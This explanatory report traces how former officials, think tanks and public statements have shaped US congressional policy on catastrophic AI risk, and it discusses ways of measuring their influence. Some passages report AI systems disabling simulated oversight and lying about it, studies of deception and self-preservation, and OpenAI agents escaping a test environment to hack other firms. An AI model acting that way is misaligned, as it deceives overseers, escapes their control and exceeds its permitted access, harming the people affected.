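# Advocacy by former officials and think tanks on catastrophic AI risk in US policy

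## Catastrophic risk, policy advocacy and how influence is judged

Since about 2023, former national security officials, former members of Congress and technology policy think tanks have urged the US government to treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible cause of catastrophe, including human extinction. They write public letters, publish reports, brief congressional staff, testify at hearings and comment on draft bills. Some also raise money for elections.

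Members of Congress now use much of the same vocabulary as the advocates and have introduced bills on the same subject, but this does not show that the advocates caused it. AI companies, researchers, state legislators and journalists press the same members at the same time, and AI systems fail in public often enough to draw attention even without advocacy.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Most of these advocates use "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of an event that kills very large numbers of people or seriously harms human civilisation worldwide. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its future prospects.

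The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, passed as part of that year's defence bill, defines global catastrophic risk and existential risk in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk covers only extinction, so a permanent worldwide tyranny would not qualify. The list of example threats includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", but does not name AI. The Secretary of Homeland Security must report to Congress on these threats every ten years, with expert estimates of how likely they are over the next 30 years and how bad they would be.

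Bills aimed at AI companies set a far lower bar. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on the most capable AI models, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A low threshold is practical for regulators, who have to act on events they can foresee and measure. But a letter about extinction and a bill may both use the phrase "catastrophic risk" for events that differ in scale by a factor of more than a hundred million.

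A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Drafters of bills usually turn this into a numerical threshold, which in the FRONTIER Act is more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set a lower standard in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems for federal testing. Their definition covers a system that can match people in most domains if it can also work autonomously for long stretches and might modify itself in ways that escape human control.

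### Misuse and loss of control

Advocates warn that AI could lead to disaster through malicious use or through malfunctions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, places biological weapons and cyberattacks in the first category and loss of control in the second.

In a misuse case, a person intends harm and an AI system makes it easier to cause. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build a biological weapon. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations.

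Loss of control, which requires no malicious person, occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for the severe form: the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do damage. Researchers have produced parts of this scenario in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Experts disagree sharply about what this could lead to. Some consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

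In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole capability, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. No study scored highly on the last criterion. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not a probability. The verdict is cautious even though the lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk. The assessment covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

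Definitions of "loss of control" vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine it, provided there is no clear way to regain it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines the term much more broadly. It has seven alternative tests for a "loss-of-control scenario", and a system meets one of them merely by operating beyond the scope its designers intended, so a cooking chatbot that gave legal advice would arguably count.

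Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared definitions of loss of control over AI from Congress, think tanks and the research literature and found no agreed definition. They plotted twelve published scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), then proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained, but with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in extinction. They worry that without a scale like this, officials will raise false alarms over minor faults and miss the early signs of serious ones.

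The two routes overlap, since a person could deliberately direct an AI system to escape control, but they tend to lead to different requests. Someone worried about bioweapons may ask for screening of DNA orders or limits on the questions a public model will answer. Neither would do much about a system that its developer cannot correct.

### The people and organisations

US law sets different rules for what each type of body in this field may do. The government creates a federal commission to study a set question. For example, Congress established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the commissioners delivered their final report in 2021.

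A think tank produces policy research and proposals, usually as a tax-exempt charity that may lobby only within limits. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from a think tank called the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes watching for loss of control with the "indications and warning" method, which intelligence agencies use to spot a developing threat from early signs.

A 501(c)(4), an advocacy nonprofit named after its section of the tax code, may lobby without a fixed limit and take some part in elections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former congressman Brad Carson, is one. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a prominent super PAC that AI investors and executives launched in 2025 to fight strict AI rules, mostly opposes the groups in this history.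 Some letters come from individuals rather than an organisation. The researchers and executives who signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023 shared little besides that text, although a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, collected their names.

A former official, here, is someone who has left a senior post in defence, intelligence, diplomacy, homeland security or Congress and now speaks privately. Former officials have credibility. A representative who cannot judge a claim about machine learning may trust a retired general who spent years planning for unlikely disasters. They also have access, because serving members and senior staff know them and return their calls. They understand procedure, such as which committee has jurisdiction, when the text of the defence bill closes, and what kind of instruction an agency can carry out. But they often lack technical expertise,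 so a letter signed by distinguished former officials is good evidence that serious people are worried, but rather weaker evidence that they are right.

Organisers look for names from both parties because most bills need 60 of 100 votes to pass the Senate, which one party seldom has, and because a proposal that takes several years must survive changes of majority. Sponsors of bills do the same. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate version of the 2022 Act, according to the bill tracker LegiScan (2022). The FRONTIER Act's backers include the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

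### How an idea moves through Congress

Advocates usually introduce an idea in a briefing, a private meeting where they explain a problem to members of Congress or, more often, to their staff. If a committee chair takes an interest, the committee may hold a public hearing with witnesses. A member introduces a bill, and the chamber's leadership refers it to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. Most bills go no further, but a few reach markup, where committee members debate, amend and vote on the text. A bill that clears committee still needs floor time, a majority vote, passage by the other chamber in identical words and the president's signature.

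The FRONTIER Act shows how slowly legislation can move, even for sponsors with good standing. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the draft because a single bill of that breadth would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the safety provisions went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. By 17 September none of the eleven had reached the floor, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the safety bill in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December.

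The most disputed part of the draft was preemption, the power of a federal law or policy to override state laws. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, the draft would have barred states from regulating how developers build AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them.

Measures can also become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, members try to attach other measures to it, either by amendment in committee or on the floor, or in the final negotiations between the chambers. This complicates any count of successes and failures. LegiScan lists the stand-alone bill behind the 2022 Act as having died in the Senate, although the Act became law that same month.

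### Four levels of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from a mention in a speech to a new statute. It helps to separate four levels:

- attention: members talk about the issue;
- agenda: they take it up formally, for instance in a hearing;
- text: a proposal enters a bill;
- outcome: a law or a government decision changes.

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. Fathom, a nonprofit, has for some time promoted a scheme in which the government licenses independent organisations to check AI developers' safety work. The FRONTIER Act contains such a scheme, and Fathom (2026) welcomed it in a press release the day the bill was introduced. This match in the text is not yet an outcome, and the press release does not prove that Fathom's work put the clause there.

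Political scientists have long struggled to measure influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences, and describes three ways to test for it. Little in these methods is specific to the EU.

Process tracing means reconstructing, step by step, what the group wanted, whom it approached, whether it gained access, how officials responded, and how much of its request the final decision included. This lets a researcher who knows one case well check rival explanations. But much lobbying happens in private, and a gap in the record can look like a lack of influence, so the method tends to underestimate influence.

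Researchers can also survey or interview the participants about who had influence. This method is simple and can detect influence through any channel, but it measures reputation for influence. Groups may exaggerate their role to please members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür notes that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained that they were weak and the other side was powerful.

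The third method, preference attainment, compares the result with what a group wanted. Suppose one can place positions on a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (strict licensing). Call the group's ideal *g*, the government's starting position *s* and its final position *f*. One version of the measure, which Dür takes from a study of European legislation, is then

influence = |*g* − *s*| − |*g* − *f*|

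If a group wants 10 and the government moves from 3 to 6, the group's score is 7 − 4 = 3, the number of points the government moved towards it. The formula doesn't account for why the government moved. Public opinion, a larger ally or an accident could have produced the same change, so the method tends to overestimate influence. It can also underestimate influence. If opponents were pulling the government towards 0 and the group held it at 3, the score is zero, although the group may have achieved a great deal. A campaign that only blocks preemption of state laws would score zero for the same reason.

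Dür recommends combining methods, since the biases of process tracing and preference attainment may partly cancel out. He concedes that this takes more work per case, and he does not say what to do when the methods disagree.

### The counterfactual problem

A hypothetical case shows why accounts of influence often disagree. In March, forty former officials publish a letter asking Congress to make AI developers report serious incidents within three days. In May, an AI agent disables the booking systems of several hospitals. In June, a senator introduces a bill with a three-day reporting rule. The signatories cite the matching deadline as evidence of their influence, while the senator's staff say that calls from the hospitals prompted the bill. Determining the letter's effect would require knowing what would have happened without it.

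The signatories get the highest possible score for preference attainment here. Interviews produce two accounts, each of which suits the person giving it. Process tracing could reveal more if the right document survived. An April draft containing the three-day rule would rule out the hospital failure as the source of that clause, whereas a similar bill introduced by the same senator two years earlier would weaken the case that the letter had influence. Both causes may also have contributed, since the hospital failure could explain why the bill came in June and the letter could explain why it specified three days.

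In July 2026, news that an OpenAI model had escaped its constraints broke in the same week that Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to the L.A. Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The news may have helped the bill's reception, but it cannot explain why the sponsors wrote safety rules for the largest models, because Saxena's account shows that the June discussion draft already contained them. The dates do not show who or what persuaded the sponsors before June.

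The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of such coincidences in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent streams. In the first, problems come to notice through crises, statistics and complaints. In the second, specialists develop and refine proposals, often for years and without attention from anyone in power. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and the turnover of officials. Occasionally the streams meet and a window of opportunity opens, usually for a short time. Policy entrepreneurs invest time, money and reputation in a proposal and wait for such a window so they can attach it to a problem that politicians suddenly want to solve.

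In Kingdon's account, a law often can't be credited to the letter or the incident alone. A crisis can open the window for legislation, but a member in a hurry will use a text that already exists. The advocates' influence would then show up more in a law's content than in its timing. The weakness of Kingdon's account is that it can fit almost any story after the fact, because a window is easiest to recognise once a policy has passed through it. A claim of influence is stronger when it rests on records from before the window opened, such as dated drafts, meeting logs and sponsors' statements from a year earlier.

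## Public statements warning of extinction and superintelligence

Four short statements on the dangers of advanced AI gained wide publicity between March 2023 and July 2026. The signatories asked for quite different things, and in one case for nothing specific, though critics and journalists have often read the statements as calls to stop AI.

### The pause letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to a pause quickly. The letter also proposed longer-term measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power,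 outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Most signatories first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

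The letter's central request was a pause, but as Fortune (2023) pointed out, it did not explain how anyone would verify one. It also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4." FLI replied to complaints about the missing definition that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above a set threshold. The FRONTIER Act later used a computation threshold too, though FLI was far from the only group to suggest one.

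None of the major companies paused. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*. FLI followed the letter with a memorandum to a Senate subcommittee, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the record of a hearing on 16 May. The record also contains letters from the Chamber of Progress, Stability AI and one member of the Alphabet Workers Union, so the memorandum's inclusion shows little more than that FLI took part.

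In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi regrets having welcomed the letter. He argues that opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, by claiming that they must all want an immediate pause. If he is right, the letter drew attention, but some of that attention hurt FLI and its cause.

### One sentence on extinction, May 2023

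The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, is a single 22-word sentence that calls for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researcher David Krueger had proposed one sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree on it.

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement at launch. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ted Lieu, a serving Democratic congressman from California, also appears on the list. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. FLI had learned the need for such checks in March, when its letter leaked early and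 pranksters added false signatures.

The organisers say in the preamble that they want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take these risks seriously. A concern is common knowledge when people share it, know that others share it, and know that the others know this too. A scientist who feared extinction might have kept quiet to avoid ridicule, but speaking up is easier once Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, have publicly expressed the same fear.

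The signatories did not ask any particular person or institution to take a specific action. Preference attainment therefore can't measure the statement's influence, because the formula requires a group's ideal policy and the one-sentence statement doesn't include one. Any effect should appear in how officials talk. When reporters asked about the statement, President Biden's press secretary replied that the country had to mitigate AI's risks in order to seize its opportunities, but she might have said the same at any time that year, even without the statement.

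The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the record of a hearing on 25 July 2023, offers better evidence of the statement's influence. Senator Blumenthal told his three witnesses that "many more than just the three of you" had raised the threat of extinction. The witnesses, Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had all signed the Center's statement eight weeks earlier. But Blumenthal did not name the statement in his opening remarks, and he had also read the witnesses' written testimony and heard from constituents who found AI "scary". He went on to suggest rules such as licences for high-risk development and testing by independent bodies, none of which appear in the one-sentence statement. The statement probably helped to make extinction a respectable subject for a Senate hearing, which drew attention to the risk and perhaps had some influence on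 the agenda.

### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

FLI published another statement, 30 words long, on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The preamble uses the usual definition of superintelligence, so the prohibition would not cover present-day chatbots and scientific tools.

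Russell, who signed, wrote that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (FLI press release, Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His reading is strained because the text centers on the word "prohibition", although its two conditions do mean that the ban could end.

Former officials and political figures were far more prominent than in 2023. When thezvi looked at the statement's web page, the first ten names included Mike Mullen, Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman from New York. Mullen, a retired admiral, had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Rice had been Obama's national security adviser and, as Gizmodo noted, director of Biden's Domestic Policy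 Council. Bannon had worked in the White House for part of 2017 as Donald Trump's chief strategist, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) presented him as a media figure. His large audience among Trump's supporters probably mattered more to the organisers than his months in government. FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also counts seven former members of Congress "from both sides of the aisle" without naming them.

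FLI assembled this mixture deliberately. CBS News described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement at a time when his White House staff wanted fewer limits on AI. Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, gave religious conservatives further reason to listen, and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti did the same for Catholics. The White House could easily have dismissed a list made up of scientists and Democrats. FLI then advertised the contrast, asking its newsletter readers who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter. Odd pairings also make good headlines, such as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

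The most senior former officials seem to have contributed little beyond their names. FLI's press release has comments from more than a dozen people, including Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry, but none from Rice, Bannon or Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, did explain his concern, writing that nobody should unleash a technology potentially smarter than humanity and just as lethal until its developers know that it cannot escape human control.

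Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told CBS News that the aim was to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in. Changing public attitudes in this way could take years to lead to a bill. The immediate response in Congress was modest. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, wrote that developers and policymakers must consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers".

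More than ten months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill similar to FLI's proposal. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as described in the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. FLI's signatories, however, had asked for a ban that could be lifted, and the pause and the regulator are closer to the 2023 letter. In their announcement, Sanders and Casar justify the bill by citing recent cases of AI systems escaping control and the companies' past promises to stop if their models became unsafe. They do not mention any public statement. Both sponsors come from the left of Congress, while the statement's signatories were a broader group. The similarity between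 the texts is suggestive, but on this evidence the statement can be credited only with drawing attention.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement. They feared that AI systems would soon do much of the research that produces their successors, and that progress would then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. Because any company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such development. One such tool would be a reliable way to check that every company had slowed down.

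The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said many of them wanted only the option of a pause with a third party's support. Press coverage soon dropped this distinction. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opens with the claim that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

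The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 a week later. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Andrew Trask divided the early signatures by staff numbers from LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed, figures that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. LinkedIn totals are rough, but the order of the companies is probably right.

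The statement came one week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a breach can open the kind of policy window Kingdon described, and it makes the statement's effect hard to isolate.

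### Insiders, former officials and attention from Congress

On the public record, insiders drew slightly more attention from Congress than former officials did. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition within a week and said he was concerned by "the serious warnings from the people building them" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The witnesses at the 2023 hearing were a chief executive and two scientists. Beyer's comment on the 2025 statement praised its thinkers and did not single out the admiral or the national security adviser.

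Insiders have an advantage because they know the systems at first hand and appear to speak against their financial interest when they ask the government for the means to slow down their own employers. The timing also helped them. Gottheimer wrote about the escaped models before he mentioned the letter, and nobody can know how he would have responded in a month without such news. On 10 August, 19 House members asked the Speaker for hearings with AI chief executives (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They cited the hacking incidents at length but did not cite the employees' statement, so the news alone was enough to prompt some members to act.

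In September, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would help businesses and federal agencies find and stop unauthorised AI agents on their networks (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The bill addresses the July breach much better than it does the employees' request for tools to pace research. State legislators stayed closer to the statement's language. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Office of Sen. Gounardes), they called on the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify.

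"Pacing the Frontier" clearly drew attention in Congress. A search limited to Congress could miss other effects, because the employees addressed the US government as a whole and the executive branch could begin such an effort without a new law. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to former officials. They do much of their work in private meetings, which produce no press releases, and FLI recruited them partly to reassure people who distrust AI companies and scientists.

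### Broad texts and specific ones

Each clause in a public statement gives somebody a reason not to sign. If 1,000 prominent people would sign a general warning, and each specific demand put off a fifth of those still willing, five demands would leave about 328 signatories (1,000 × 0.8⁵). Organisers who want a long or varied list of signatories therefore cut the text until it contains little to object to.

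According to thezvi, "Pacing the Frontier" kept people's support by asking for preparation rather than action, using "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and not spelling out how bad things could get. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". He pointed to the phrase "address emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean today's security failures while a signatory privately meant the end of humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the drafters were right to leave it that way.

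To turn the 2025 statement on superintelligence into law, legislators would have to decide which scientists count towards a "broad scientific consensus", how many must agree, and who certifies that they do. "Strong public buy-in" could mean an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress. Legislators would also need a test for superintelligence that works before anyone has built it.

Dean Ball, who had recently left a post as an AI adviser in the Trump White House, criticised the 2025 statement. He argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need a global authority with enormous power. He also could not see how safety research would continue under a ban that lasts until someone proves the technology safe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

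The writer Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement of values lets people discover that they agree and then work out a plan. Tegmark drew a comparison with child labour, arguing that campaigners could rightly demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a child labour law is far easier to carry out.

The Sanders and Casar bill lends some support to both Alexander and Ball. Legislators eventually wrote a detailed prohibition, as Alexander would have hoped, though there is no evidence that the statement caused it. But the bill includes a cabinet-level agency, a "corporate death penalty" and prison terms of up to 20 years. It is hard to imagine Bannon, Rice and two evangelical leaders all signing on to those terms, which was roughly Ball's point.

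Ball signed "Pacing the Frontier" nine months after this argument, when he worked for OpenAI. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. His signature suggests that a modest request can gain support from people who reject a ban, but such a request can't settle the disagreement about what to do once the tools exist.

### Objections to the signatories

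After the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is that warning of extinction makes AI seem powerful and therefore worth buying, and that executives who truly feared extinction would stop building it. FLI had faced a similar charge over the pause letter. It replied that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but that existing systems were already dangerous, citing a drug-discovery model that researchers had used to generate novel biochemical weapons. It also denied ignoring present harms such as discrimination.

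The criticism that these statements are publicity for AI companies has some merit for the one with three AI chief executives among its first signatories, but much less for the 2025 statement, in which FLI accused the companies of racing towards disaster. Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major US developers about the 2025 statement but did not expect them to sign it.

Regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own benefit, is a more serious worry. A licensing scheme, for example, may cost a large developer little but keep small competitors out. The sentence on extinction proposes no rule that could favour the companies, but signing it may have helped executives appear to be responsible advisers when senators began to discuss licences. "Pacing the Frontier" is more open to this charge, because an agreement among the leading companies to slow down together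 would resemble a cartel. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, acknowledged that a slowdown would raise antitrust problems. His colleague Jason Wolfe argued that democratic processes, not individual labs, should set the pace. That answer is reasonable, but a government without its own experts would still depend on the companies to design the tools.

A third complaint is that many signatories know little about AI. This applies to Prince Harry and, to a lesser degree, to former officials such as Mullen and Rice. FLI's defence is that the decision belongs to everyone. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that the developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable. This defence works for the condition of public buy-in, since an actor's opinion counts as much as a professor's there. But only the signatures of researchers such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell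 add credibility to the claim that superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

### What a signature count cannot show

In *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, Nolan (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories to the Statement on Superintelligence on the day of its release. By 2026, the Future of Life Institute's website showed a total of 134,015. That is about a hundred times the number who signed "Pacing the Frontier", although "Pacing the Frontier" received the clearer endorsement from a member of Congress. Not all of the statement's signatories live in the United States, but if they did, there would be about 300 in each House district of some 760,000 residents.

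A count also leaves out everyone who saw the text and declined to sign. Trask's percentages improve on a bare total, but an employee who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their job or never opened the email. Some signatories were also cautious. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the first day's list has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, of whom only 70 left a public comment.

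People who signed the same text disagreed widely in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down to survive. Another OpenAI employee, who signed under the name viemccoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to a "pantheon of artificial superintelligences".

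## Letters from former officials with a specific request

Some advocates write to a named official and request a specific action. The results of such letters are easier to check than those of a broad warning. If the signatories ask the Secretary of Commerce to stop a sale, for example, one can check whether it went ahead. The request also shows what danger the signatories have in mind. In the best-documented of these letters, that danger was the Chinese military, not AI itself.

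### Twenty names against the H20

The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips American companies may sell to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed its H20 to stay just under the department's limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, which amounted to a ban. It changed its mind in July, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the government had promised the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to talks with Beijing over rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025).

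On 28 July, about two weeks after the reversal, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), the advocacy nonprofit that Brad Carson leads, sent Lutnick a letter with twenty signatures. The signatories asked him to "reverse course" and keep blocking sales of advanced AI chips to China.

Nine of the twenty signatories listed a former government post beside their names. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Stewart Baker had been an assistant secretary of homeland security and, before that, general counsel of the National Security Agency. David Feith had worked at the National Security Council and as a deputy assistant secretary of state, while Diana Banks Thompson and Lloyd Thrall had both been deputy assistant secretaries of defence. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, and Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, bring the number who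 had served in government to at least eleven. Most of the others worked at think tanks. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* gave a higher count of "more than 20 former national security officials".

The signatories did not state their parties, but they had served presidents of both parties. Liza Tobin worked on China policy at the National Security Council under Trump and then Biden, and Carson served in Congress as a Democrat. Several of the think tank signatories came from the right, including Oren Cass of American Compass and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation. Their names probably mattered as much as the former officials' in a letter to a Republican cabinet member.

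David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had defended the sales by calling the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip". The signatories replied that it was very good at inference, the computing a trained model does each time it answers a question. They wrote that it beat the H100, a more famous chip that the administration would not let China buy, on such tasks. Recent "reasoning" models owe much of their improvement to extra computing during inference, so a strong inference chip could help Chinese developers reach the frontier. The signatories cited a report on the H20 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Tim Fist, one of the report's three authors, also signed the letter.

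They also argued that chips were scarce. Each H20 uses components and factory capacity that could have gone into chips for American developers, and China's largest technology companies had ordered $16 billion worth. Their evidence of a shortage was uneven. The article they cited to show that Nvidia's newest chips had sold out dated from October 2024. They also cited a projection in which American data centres would need 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, a scenario they called unlikely.

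The military argument was stronger. The buyers were "nominally civilian companies", but China has a policy of Military-Civil Fusion, under which its armed forces adapt commercial technology. The signatories expected the People's Liberation Army to use H20s and the models that ran on them for autonomous weapons, surveillance and faster decisions in battle. They added that a reversal would damage export controls in general, because Beijing might demand further concessions and some of the 24 other countries that needed a licence might do the same.

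In ARI's press release, MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*, Cass said that American executives had handed technology to China for years in the hope of a lasting foothold there, and that China had dropped them once it had its own alternatives.

Five Senate Democrats, including minority leader Chuck Schumer, sent the administration a similar letter. The Hill reported that at least one key Republican had also voiced concern. The Commerce Department did not respond when Export Compliance Daily asked about the two letters.

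### From the H20 to the H200

The administration kept to its decision and then went further. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the profits, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. Senators protested in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December, pointing out that Trump's decision came hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network that smuggled the same chips into China (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

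According to press accounts that the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted to Lutnick, White House officials made the change because they believed one of Huawei's systems already performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system. On this view, a ban mainly helps Huawei, because Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei and fund its improvement. In testimony in January 2026, Pottinger called it a "fantasy" that sales would hold Huawei back.

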